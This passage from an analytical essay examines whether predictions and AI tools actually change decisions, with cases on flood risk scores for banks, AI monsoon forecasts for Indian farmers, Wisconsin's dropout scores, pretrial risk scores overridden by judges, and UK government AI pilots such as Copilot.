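| Share of the top quarter of losses falling on the four large domestic banks | About 40% with each provider |

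The first row matters to a loan officer whose bank refuses any loan against a high-risk site, because for about 5,600 sites the decision depends on which provider the bank subscribes to. The scores do carry some information, since the three providers agreed on 391 sites and would have agreed on a few dozen at most if their scores were unrelated. But a score that carries some information can still be too weak to act on, like the rainfall model that was right 57% of the time.

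A supervisor at the central bank has other choices, such as which banks to question and whether flood losses are big enough to need new rules. The supervisor would reach much the same answer to both with any of the three data sources, because errors about individual sites partly cancel when added up across thousands of sites. Similarly, GARP found that damage rose sensibly with hazard when it averaged across vendors, although the relationship was extremely variable between vendors.

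The flood scores may not have been relevant to the supervisor's choice of banks. Large banks make a lot of the loans, and the study used the same loans and sites with all three providers. If the four big banks also hold about 40% of the lending, almost any flood data, even random numbers, would pick out the same four, and the supervisor could have named them from the loan books alone. The scores could still help show the size of the losses, since an average loss of 5% would call for a very different response from one of 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues do, however, find that losses are much more concentrated by site than lending is, with the top 5% of loss-making sites accounting for over 90% of the projected loss.

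The loan officer can also use a weak score to decide whether to have the site inspected. Suppose a loan would earn the bank 1 million, and a flood would cost it 5 million. Refusing the loan outright makes sense only if the chance of a flood is above 20%. Paying an engineer 20,000 to inspect the site makes sense at any chance above 0.5%, assuming the engineer can tell for certain whether it will flood. So a flag from one provider may justify an inspection but fall far short of justifying a refusal. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest using the scores as a second-layer screen.

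Comparing vendors doesn't show which of them is right. The middle half of companies' projected losses spans 0.18% of loan value with S&P's coarser data, 0.52% with JBA's finer data and 0.55% with Swiss Re's. Zhang and colleagues call the wider spread more decision-relevant. It would be if the finer data are also more accurate, but inaccurate scores can be widely spread too. Kelly wants vendors to test their models against actual floods and publish their assumptions. Until banks can check those assumptions, he expects climate risk to affect their disclosures more than the amount of capital they hold, which would make much of the modelling symbolic use.

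### The date the rains arrive

In much of India, farmers get most of their rain in one season of about four months, and they have to choose crops and prepare land before they know when the season will start. If they sow after the first showers and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die. If they wait too long, they lose part of the season. The India Meteorological Department has long forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, several weeks ahead, but that date is little help in predicting when the rains will reach other parts of the country. Its more local forecasts covered only the next one to three days. Amir Jina, an economist on the forecasting project, explains in the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* that once the rain starts it can be too late to change crops or plant more land.

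There was a named decision, a user and a date, but no product arrived in time. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages giving the chance that the monsoon would start locally in the next few weeks. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* how they built the forecasts by starting from the decision farmers had to make.

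They predicted the monsoon's onset, which they defined as the first substantial five-day wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within a month, because farmers can safely sow after such a start. They also ignored rain that fell before the monsoon reached Kerala, since farmers in focus groups didn't regard April and May showers as the monsoon.

The forecasters sent probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can accept. A 30% chance of a false start to the rains may be too much for a family that lives off its crop but acceptable to one with a salary. The forecasters can't tell which family is which, so any simple instruction to sow or wait would be wrong for many.

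The team then asked what a farmer would believe without the forecast. Forecasters usually compare their work with the historical record, but a farmer also knows whether the rains have come yet. In one region, the record gives a 9% chance that the onset falls in the week after 26 June. If the rains have not come by then, which happens in only about a fifth of years, the chance rises to 42%. In those years, a model that gave a 25% chance would look much better than the record, but it would be worse than the estimate any farmer could make knowing that the rains had not come.

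AI weather models alone did not meet this tougher standard. These models learn from past weather and take much less computing power to run than physics-based models. The team's companion study, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), tested six of them on the local onset, and the team chose two, one from Google and one from the European weather centre. At longer lead times, these two didn't reliably beat the farmer's own updated expectation, but a statistical blend of both models and that expectation did. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's error score was about 15% lower than that of the farmer's expectation one week ahead, with smaller gains up to four weeks ahead.

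The 2025 season was a good test of the forecasts because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Anyone who sowed in response to the early start would have sown too soon. The forecasts did about as well as in a normal year, while predictions based on the historical record did badly.

Some good forecasts still reached farmers too late for them to use. In seven of the 28 grid squares that received forecasts, the first message went out after the onset.

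Wording mattered as well. PxD (2026), a non-profit that runs advice services for farmers, tested several versions of the message. Farmers understood a probability better as "20 in 100", liked to see a phrase such as "high chance" next to the number, and preferred "continuous rainy season" to technical terms. Lemos and colleagues recommend this kind of contact with users. Testing the message with a small number of farmers and then sending it to millions, as the team did, is one way to limit the cost.

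The forecasts also depended on work done without this decision in mind. The rain-gauge record goes back 124 years, and the AI models were built to predict weather worldwide. Only the last stage was designed for Indian farmers. A funder who applied the six steps strictly at every stage might have declined to fund the rain gauges.

### Did farmers change what they did?

Aitken and colleagues argue that the best test of a seasonal forecast is whether farmers change their decisions. A single year's harvest or profit is a poor guide because it reflects only one of the outcomes the farmer was preparing for. A cautious farmer who buys drought-resistant seed after a worrying forecast may harvest less and still have chosen well. If farmers understand the forecast and are free to ignore it, those who change course must expect to be better off. The test is unreliable if they misunderstand it, because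 a farmer who reads a 30% chance of rain as a promise will also change course.

There is good experimental evidence for an earlier forecast that did not use these AI models. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, ran a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana. Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast of the monsoon's onset about 40 days ahead, farmers in 50 were offered insurance, and farmers in the other 100 received neither. The forecast that year was for an average monsoon, so whether it was good or bad news depended on what each farmer had expected.

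J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that, after receiving the forecast, farmers who had expected a late monsoon planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Those who had expected an early one planted 22% less land. Those whose expectations matched the forecast did not change how much land they planted or whether they grew a cash crop. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all the farmers who received the forecast. The effect on profits is unclear, partly because floods hit many of the villages.

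The forecast was still decision-relevant for the farmers who had expected an average monsoon, because in another year it might have led them to plant less. Someone who counted only changed plans would think it useless, as they might a sepsis alarm that rarely goes off.

The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) counts six rigorous randomised trials of weather forecasts, and farmers changed what they did in five of them.

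The evidence on the 2025 messages themselves is thinner. After they went out, call-centre staff surveyed farmers by phone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports a minister's statement to parliament that between 31% and 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions. But farmers adjust their plans every year as the weather develops, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the messages. Farmers may also overstate how helpful a government message was when a government caller asks about it.

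PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in a third state, Odisha. Farmers in 57 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, received the forecast by automated voice call and text, while farmers in 61 other blocks received only the text. Researchers surveyed 2,058 of these farmers. Because both groups got the forecast, the trial measures what the calls added. If it finds no difference, the forecast may have been useless, or the text may have been enough. With about a thousand farmers in each group, the trial could reliably detect a gap of around 6 percentage points in the share who changed their plans. If neighbours tend to act alike, the gap would need to be larger.

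The trial's registration (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) lists it as completed but gives no results. It also shows that the researchers added a second survey on harvests, sales and spending, and moved the end date from December 2025 to June 2026.

The forecast can be worth sending even if it helps only a few of the farmers who receive it. PxD's services have cost an average of 58 cents per user per year. At that cost, if only one farmer in fifty planted differently because of the forecasts, each of those farmers would need to gain 29 dollars a year for the service to break even. A text message probably costs much less. By the same reasoning, a fairly modest forecast for 38 million farms can be worth funding, even though a 3 million dollar river model for one town is not.

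The government went ahead without waiting for the trial. By March 2026, it was planning to scale up for that year's season based on the phone surveys, as Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports. In May, the meteorological department launched its own AI monsoon forecast, according to Mukherjee (2026), *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

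## Predicting who needs help when public services are short of capacity

Schools, employment offices and child-protection agencies use prediction models to choose whom to help first, but they could spend the same money on more staff. Whether a model is worth building depends on whether the service lacks knowledge of who needs help or the means to help them. An Indian farmer can act alone on a monsoon forecast, but a pupil predicted to drop out of school depends on a counsellor or tutor, who may not have time for more pupils.

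### Wisconsin's dropout scores

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department began using its Dropout Early Warning System to estimate how likely every public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) was to finish high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school, including test scores, family income, race and school size. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

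The department advised schools to start with the high-risk pupils but did not require it, and schools chose their own next steps, such as counselling or tutoring. This was still a problem four years in. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, looked to national programmes for ways to help schools act on the scores. Knowles had built the system. Under the six-step test, the score had a user and a date, but nobody had written down the options.

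The predictions were good. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 pupils with their outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and under 70% of high-risk pupils. The scores were too pessimistic for all three groups, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order, which is what a counsellor needs when deciding whom to help first.

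The ranking was less reliable across racial groups. White pupils with scores of around 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-white pupils with scores of around 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these white pupils first, although one aim of the system was to help pupils from disadvantaged groups.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and below the cut-off for "high risk". These pupils were nearly identical apart from the label, so any jump in graduation at the cut-off should reflect how schools responded to the label. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6.

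That would be a big effect, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. If it held for all the roughly 7,150 pupils labelled high risk in each year group, the label would produce about 340 extra graduates a year. The interval includes zero, but a decision analyst would still take the estimate into account. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, though, and it may overstate the gain to the state. If counsellors had a fixed number of hours and moved some of them from moderate-risk to high-risk pupils, part of the estimated effect would come from help that moderate-risk pupils lost.

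Trials elsewhere were no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 Midwestern schools were randomly assigned to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly lower rates of chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

### Predicting from the school instead of the pupil

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the available data on past eighth-graders and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the school-level model's group.

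The full model is better at finding likely dropouts, but they argue that the difference doesn't matter to the decision. Suppose tutoring adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating. A pupil can gain the full 5 points only if their chance is 95% or lower to begin with, and both models pick groups well below that. Tutoring either group would therefore produce the same number of extra graduates.

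This assumes that tutoring raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If it instead got one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise drop out to graduate, tutoring 7,150 pupils would produce about 350 extra graduates a year using the full model to choose them and about 285 using the school-level model. The individual scores would then add about 65 graduates a year. But the pupils chosen with the school-level model have better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because the state had no good measure of what its interventions achieved.

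Targeting schools rather than individual pupils also allows measures such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the state could identify them without a model. But this approach misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of pupils in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were outside the school-level model's high-risk group.

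The result also depends on Wisconsin being heavily segregated, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places like New York City. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which choosing individuals to help works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is large.

Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that predicting from the school was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores, effective 12 October 2023. It told district administrators that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of school staff and students.

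### More interviews or better predictions

Wisconsin's case suggests that a service can have good predictions and still lack the means to act on them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives a way to work out whether a service should pay for better predictions or for more capacity to act on them.

They start with what they call a screening problem. A service wants to find the worst-off people in a population, who make up a share β of it, but it has staff to screen only a share α. A model predicts how each person will fare, and the service screens those with the worst predictions. The value of the arrangement, V, is the share of the worst-off whom it screens. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves, V depends on only three numbers:

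$$V(\alpha,\beta,R^2)=\frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\,\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\,\rho\big)}{\beta},\qquad \rho=\sqrt{R^2}$$

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, and its square root ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that someone falls below both cut-offs, meaning that they are among the worst-off and are screened by the service.

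The prediction-access ratio (PAR) is the gain from screening more people divided by the gain from predicting better. If V₀ is the value of today's arrangement, V₁ its value when the service screens a larger share of people with the same model, and V₂ its value when the service screens the same share with a model that has a higher R², then:

$$\text{PAR}=\frac{V_1-V_0}{V_2-V_0}$$

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of a service that can screen 20% of people, in a population where 20% are at risk, using a model with an R² of 0.25. Suppose this is an employment office with 10,000 new jobseekers a year, 2,000 of whom will be out of work for a long time. Interviewing 2,000 people at random would reach 400 of them. With the model, the office reaches about 870, or 44% of those at risk. If it doubles its interviews to 4,000, it reaches about 1,380 (69%). If it keeps to 2,000 interviews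 but raises R² to 0.45, it reaches about 1,090 (54%). Doubling the interviews therefore reaches about 510 more at-risk people, 2.4 times the gain of about 215 from improving the model.

The office should expand screening only if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better model, is less than the ratio, so a ratio above 1 isn't enough by itself to justify hiring. If the 2,000 extra interviews cost 200,000 euros a year, the model is the better buy only if it costs less than about 85,000 euros a year. A model costing a million euros a year would be too expensive for one office, but twenty similar offices could share it for 50,000 euros each, while each would have to pay for its own interviews.

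The ratio also depends on how large the two changes are. Doubling the number of interviews and adding 0.2 to R² are both large changes, and the second may be impossible at any price. The rule compares only two ways of spending the money. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) builds on the ratio to examine a wider range of design choices.

### Why the first and last improvements pay most

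Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort", because improving it is most valuable when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. The table illustrates this with the employment office. It gives the number of extra people the office would find by raising R² by 0.01, or by doing 100 more interviews, from three starting points.

| R² at the start | Found by raising R² by 0.01 | Found by 100 more interviews | Prediction-access ratio |
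|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 31 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 112 | 41 | 0.37 |

When predictions are weak, the gain from ranking people is roughly proportional to the correlation between predictions and outcomes. R² is the square of that correlation, so a model that explains just 1% of the variation has a correlation of 0.1, which is enough to do noticeably better than picking names at random. The flood council got nothing from its first gains in accuracy because they couldn't move it across its threshold. The office, by contrast, will interview 2,000 people in any case, so even a weak ranking changes who gets interviewed.

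When the model explains nearly all the variation in outcomes, it misplaces only people close to the cut-off. Their number depends on the typical size of an error, which is the square root of the unexplained variation. When 1% of the variation is unexplained, errors are still about a tenth as large as the spread of outcomes, so removing that last 1% corrects many mistakes. The office already interviews as many people as are at risk, so once its predictions are perfect, more interviews would find nobody else at risk.

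Most real systems are in between. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small equal steps, the ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the share at risk is between 3% and 50%, and the service can screen no more people than are at risk. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is tiny. If the office could interview only 100 of its 10,000 jobseekers, it would find about 71 of the 2,000 at risk. With perfect prediction it would find 100, and with the existing model and a second hundred interviews it would find about 130.

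### German jobseekers

To test whether this holds outside the bell-curve model, they used German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and about 554,000 unemployment spells. They trained a machine-learning model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells that began in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, typical of attempts to predict how people's lives will go.

About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening a quarter of jobseekers would find 56% of these cases. To find at least 75%, an office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share at risk. With the trained model, adding screening capacity helped more than raising R² by the same amount over most of the range an office might consider. With random selection, better prediction helped more once the office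 could screen at least 10% of jobseekers.

The paper also tests a much simpler model, a decision tree with at most four questions per jobseeker that fits on one sheet of paper. Using it lowered the share of at-risk people found by between 1% and 8%. An office could make up the difference with some extra interviews, and caseworkers could see how the tree produced each prediction.

These data show how many people each approach would find, but not whether finding them helps. If an interview does nothing to shorten unemployment, neither approach is useful, whatever the ratio between them. Wisconsin's experience suggests that this is a serious possibility. The calculation is still useful to an agency that already knows its service works, because it lets the agency compare the prices of technology and staffing.

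### The cost of waiting for accuracy

An agency can also improve its predictions by waiting, since another few months of rent payments or exam results will show more clearly who is in trouble. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that waiting can make the allocation of help worse even though each prediction improves.

In their model, everyone has a fixed chance of "failing" in each period, for example by being evicted or dropping out, and people who fail leave the pool. Every period, the planner gets a new signal about each remaining person and ranks them by risk. Each new signal helps less than the last. The people at highest risk, who were the easiest to identify, also tend to leave first. Those who remain are more alike, so the planner is more likely to put two of them in the wrong order. The ranking can keep improving only if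 the average risk and the inequality in risk are low enough.

Suppose a city has 100 rent grants for 1,000 tenants. Without a grant, 100 of the tenants have a 50% chance of eviction each month and the other 900 have a 2% chance. A grant prevents eviction for the rest of the four-month programme. A rough score available today would send 60 grants to high-risk tenants and 40 to others, preventing about 59 evictions. A score that identifies every high-risk tenant will be ready in two months, but by then only 25 of them will still have their homes. Waiting for that score before handing out the grants would prevent about 22 evictions.

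Waiting for a better score can still prevent more evictions. If the high-risk tenants had a 5% chance of eviction each month and the programme ran for a year, the perfect score would prevent 38 evictions and the rough one 36. Shirali and colleagues find that high inequality or a large budget favours acting earlier. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay assumed that the marsh would still be there when the information arrived, but the tenants with the most to gain from a grant may already have been evicted by then.

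This also strengthens the case for basing predictions on facts about schools. Perdomo and colleagues point out that these facts are known when a child enrols, whereas Wisconsin's scores began in grade 5. Using those facts, the state could have sent help years earlier.

### Knowing who will fail and what would help

A prediction that someone will fail often gives little idea of what would help them. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) considers students who might drop out because they work too many hours, because they never learned the required mathematics, or both. Tutoring would help those who lack only the mathematics, and financial aid would help those who lack only the time.

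In an example of their simplest model, a college has 1,600 students. A quarter lack the mathematics and, independently, a quarter lack the time. So 900 will stay without help, 300 are held back only by mathematics, 300 only by time, and 100 by both. The college can give each student one kind of help, at a cost of $3,000 per student, and values keeping a student at $10,000.

| What the college learns about each student | Students correctly classed as staying or leaving | Net gain from acting on it |
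|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will leave | 100% | $0.9 million |
| Whether the student lacks the mathematics | 81% | $1.8 million |
| Whether mathematics is the only obstacle | 75% | $2.1 million |

A perfect prediction of who will leave has the least value. The college would tutor all 700 students who were going to leave, and 400 would leave anyway. A mathematics test is worse at predicting who will leave, but with it the college would tutor only 400 students, and 300 of them would stay. Liu and colleagues prove that, in models of this kind, a prediction of the outcome is the best single measurement only when one action would work for everyone who is going to fail.

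They show that outcome predictions are rarely part of the best set of measurements either, but the predictions can still be useful. In the example, the mathematics test and the perfect prediction are together worth 3.9 million dollars, more than the sum of their separate values. If a student passes the test but is predicted to leave, the college can infer that the student lacks only time and offer financial aid. Two tests that each identified a single obstacle would be worth 4.2 million dollars, but they might cost far more than a prediction made from records the college already holds.

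A risk score can therefore be a sensible way to choose whom a counsellor should talk to, as long as a counsellor is available to find out what is wrong. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that data-driven advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. That was the effect of the whole advising programme, so the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

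### When a better score is the right purchase

The strongest evidence for risk scores comes from child protection, where staff have to decide quickly which reports to investigate. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised workers' access to an algorithm's score. The January 2025 version of the study reports that child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access, and that the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell. The workers looked more carefully at information that the algorithm emphasised.

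*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care or gave them services, but changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Some of the fall may have come simply from moving children out of their homes, which is a benefit only if those children needed to move.

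Unlike Wisconsin's schools, these agencies had to choose between a few definite options for each report. They also already had investigators or services to assign, and the score changed who got them.

More capacity wouldn't have been a good substitute, either. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues analyze only services in which screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. But an unnecessary child-protection investigation can frighten a family, and jailing a defendant who would have turned up for trial is a serious injustice. An agency that investigates more families or detains more defendants to compensate for a poor model makes them suffer for its mistakes.

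Other services can't buy more capacity. A transplant programme has only as many livers as donors provide, and a city can't train social workers in time for this winter. The cost of expanding access is then effectively infinite, so the cost rule always favours improving prediction, as long as the improvement is worth its own cost. In the employment office example, the better model would find 215 more people at risk without any extra interviews.

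### Judges who overrule the score

A model that addresses the right decision can still lose much of its value if officials override it badly. A Swiss trial randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme estimated to help each jobseeker most. Such a recommendation is closer than a risk score to what the work on actionability calls for, but Liu, Raji and colleagues report that the caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

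*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial in a large mid-Atlantic American city. A points system used facts such as age and past convictions to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the system recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

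A judge who overrides the score may be readier to release people rather than mistaken, and so have a different decision threshold, like the four towns on the river. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared the outcomes of each judge's decisions with what would have happened if the score had chosen the same share of defendants to release. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the score did would match it at any level of leniency.

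Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of more lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants behaved when released.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the score alone at the same release rates. Around 90% of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% would have done better if they had picked their overrides at random. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

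The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, but they used relevant facts that it left out. In a survey, they reported putting more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

The study compares decisions by judges who had the score with decisions based on the score alone, so it doesn't show that the score was useless to the judges. They might have done worse without it, and release rates did drop sharply at the point where the recommendation changed to detention.

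The comparison is also fair only because the law gives judges one aim at this stage, preventing misconduct before trial, whereas sentencing has several. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing after they began receiving risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they were pursuing other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A judge who gives a young defendant a lenient sentence may know the risk and think it worth taking.

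A city could make the score's recommendations binding for pretrial release. That would probably reduce misconduct on average, but it would prevent the best judges from using what they know. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to pay attention to the most relevant facts that the score omits, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. The cost of using the score should include that training.

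## Government AI pilots and the decision to expand or stop

A public body that doesn't know whether a tool is worth its price can try it on a small scale first. The pilot provides information, but it requires licences, staff time and months of waiting, so the question to ask is what result would have changed the body's decision.

Britain is a useful case because its departments, auditors and Parliament publish so much about their pilots. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, cited a survey of 87 government bodies in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). In the survey, 70% were piloting or planning to use AI and 37% had deployed it. The committee found few examples of successful adoption at scale. It also found that the science and technology department, which led on AI across government, had no systematic way to collect lessons from the pilots.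 A witness from the department had said, "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them".

### The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars

The government agreed to fix this. In its formal reply, published in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it promised to gather lessons from a set of pilots called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, with rigorous evaluation, by May 2026. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared digital products for the rest of government, published the review that June as *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026).

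According to GDS, departments were good at finding uses for AI and trying them out in live services. AI tools summarised more than 150,000 meetings for probation staff, and a health service fund for AI diagnostics supported millions of scans. Both figures measure use. A probation service deciding whether to extend meeting summaries would also want to know how much time the summaries saved and how often they were wrong, but the review reports neither.

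Expanding the pilots proved slow and expensive. Teams repeatedly struggled to show value early, ran into procurement rules, and found that their data weren't ready. Departments also did similar work in parallel. GDS concluded that portfolios of pilots "need to be designed to inform what comes next", and that the centre of government should remove shared obstacles once instead of project by project. It is moving to fewer, larger programmes, and cites a national AI tutoring scheme and new money for AI diagnostics as early signs of the change.

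The Exemplars informed a decision about how to organise AI projects, not about any particular tool. The government probably did not need a year of pilots to make that decision. In March 2025, about five months before departments began delivering the Exemplars, the committee had already warned of duplicated effort, poor data and procurement methods unsuited to AI. Of the Exemplars' lessons, only the difficulty of showing value early was largely new. The pilots may still have been worthwhile for the help they gave probation officers and patients while they ran. That help is a benefit of using the tools, and a department can count it without claiming that it learned anything.

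The review doesn't mention any Exemplar that a department stopped. A month earlier, the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which tells government to expect failures when it pilots AI. Perhaps departments chose their projects unusually well, or perhaps they stopped some and GDS left them out. Or perhaps nobody had decided what would count as failure.

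The evidence for fewer, larger programmes is thin too. GDS found that small pilots struggled to grow, which doesn't show that large programmes do better. The National Audit Office warns that large, multi-year digital programmes have much more scope for error. They are also harder to abandon once a department has signed contracts and a minister has announced the programme, so they need stopping rules more than small pilots do.

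### What the Copilot pilot measured

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) published an unusually detailed account of one pilot. From October to December 2024, it gave 1,000 staff members licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

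The Department for Business and Trade reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) that 72% of respondents were satisfied with the tool. The evaluators counted time as lost if someone didn't use Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. On this basis, drafting a document with Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours and summarising research saved 0.8 hours, while generating images lost half an hour and scheduling lost slightly more.

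They also watched 11 people do set tasks and marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The Copilot users wrote better summaries of two reports and took under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for the others. However, they were slower and less accurate at analysing a spreadsheet. Each group had only two or three people, so these results are only weak evidence.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. They said productivity had not been a key aim, so they had collected little data on it. They had no measurements from before the pilot and used their comparison group only for interviews and the set tasks. The pilot was therefore unlikely to detect a productivity gain even if there was one, so Computing's headline, *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, is accurate but easy to misread.

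Suppose a licence costs 200 pounds a year and an hour of an official's time costs the department 25 pounds. The licence pays for itself if it produces eight extra hours of useful work a year, or about two minutes a working day. Staff in trials of Copilot reported saving far more than that. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot trial*, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved 19 minutes a day. Even if they exaggerated by a factor of five, the time saved would cover the cost of the licence.

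It is much less certain that staff put the time to use. The National Audit Office says that saving a few minutes on each of many tasks rarely frees a useful block of time, and that scattered gains don't readily add up to savings for a whole organisation. If staff save 19 minutes a day, a department needs useful work from only about 12% of that time to justify the purchase, but it might not get even that. In another example of Hubbard's measurement inversion, DBT measured the time saved in detail, although it was probably well past the threshold, and collected little data on how much of that time staff put to use, which would decide whether to buy.

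The department drew about 300 of the pilot's staff at random, so it could have compared their work with that of similar staff it had not drawn, much as in a randomised trial. The diaries underrepresent this random group, which held about 30% of the licences but sent in only 18% of the diaries. Roughly one in six of the group replied, compared with one in three volunteers. The evaluators treated the diaries as representative because both groups were equally satisfied. But that compares only people who replied, and those who found little use for Copilot may have been the least likely to fill in a diary.

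The evidence was more useful for deciding who should have a licence. In interviews, staff in human resources and commercial roles described more benefit than those in legal and policy work, where exact wording matters. Neurodivergent staff were more satisfied than others, and one with ADHD said Copilot had "levelled the playing field". The statistical evidence for this difference in satisfaction is weak. It was only just significant at the 10% level, and the evaluators listed 34 tests on training and health conditions, of which about three would be significant at that level by chance. But the department could buy licences for a small group of staff cheaply, and the interviews supported the finding, so a weak result might be enough to justify buying them.

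### What departments decided afterwards

DBT took the licences back when the pilot ended, which disappointed many users. Thomas and Woolgar wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (September 2025) that the findings would feed into internal recommendations and that a study of value for money was under way. By June 2026 the department was giving officials access to Microsoft Copilot and its own tool, DBT Assist, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). "Copilot" might mean the paid version or the separate chat version that staff in the pilot already had. DBT seems not to have published a decision about the paid licences, so 18 months after the pilot it is hard to connect its results with any decision.

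DBT Assist grew out of Redbox, an assistant built by the government's central AI team. The central team closed Redbox in December 2025, as the Department for Business and Trade explains in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. By then the department had spent two years adapting its own version to its staff's needs, and it carried on with that version. This could be wasteful duplication or a sensible response to different needs, and the only way to find out is to compare DBT Assist with the generic tools.

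Other departments bought Copilot on similar evidence. Computer Weekly reports that the tax authority, HMRC, invested in 32,000 licences and plans to have 50,000 in 2026. The purchase followed a cross-government trial with 20,000 civil servants, which included DBT's pilot and estimated that each person saved nearly two weeks a year. Copilot may suit HMRC's work better than it suits trade policy. HMRC may also need less evidence of a benefit to justify buying, or it may have planned to buy whatever the trial found.

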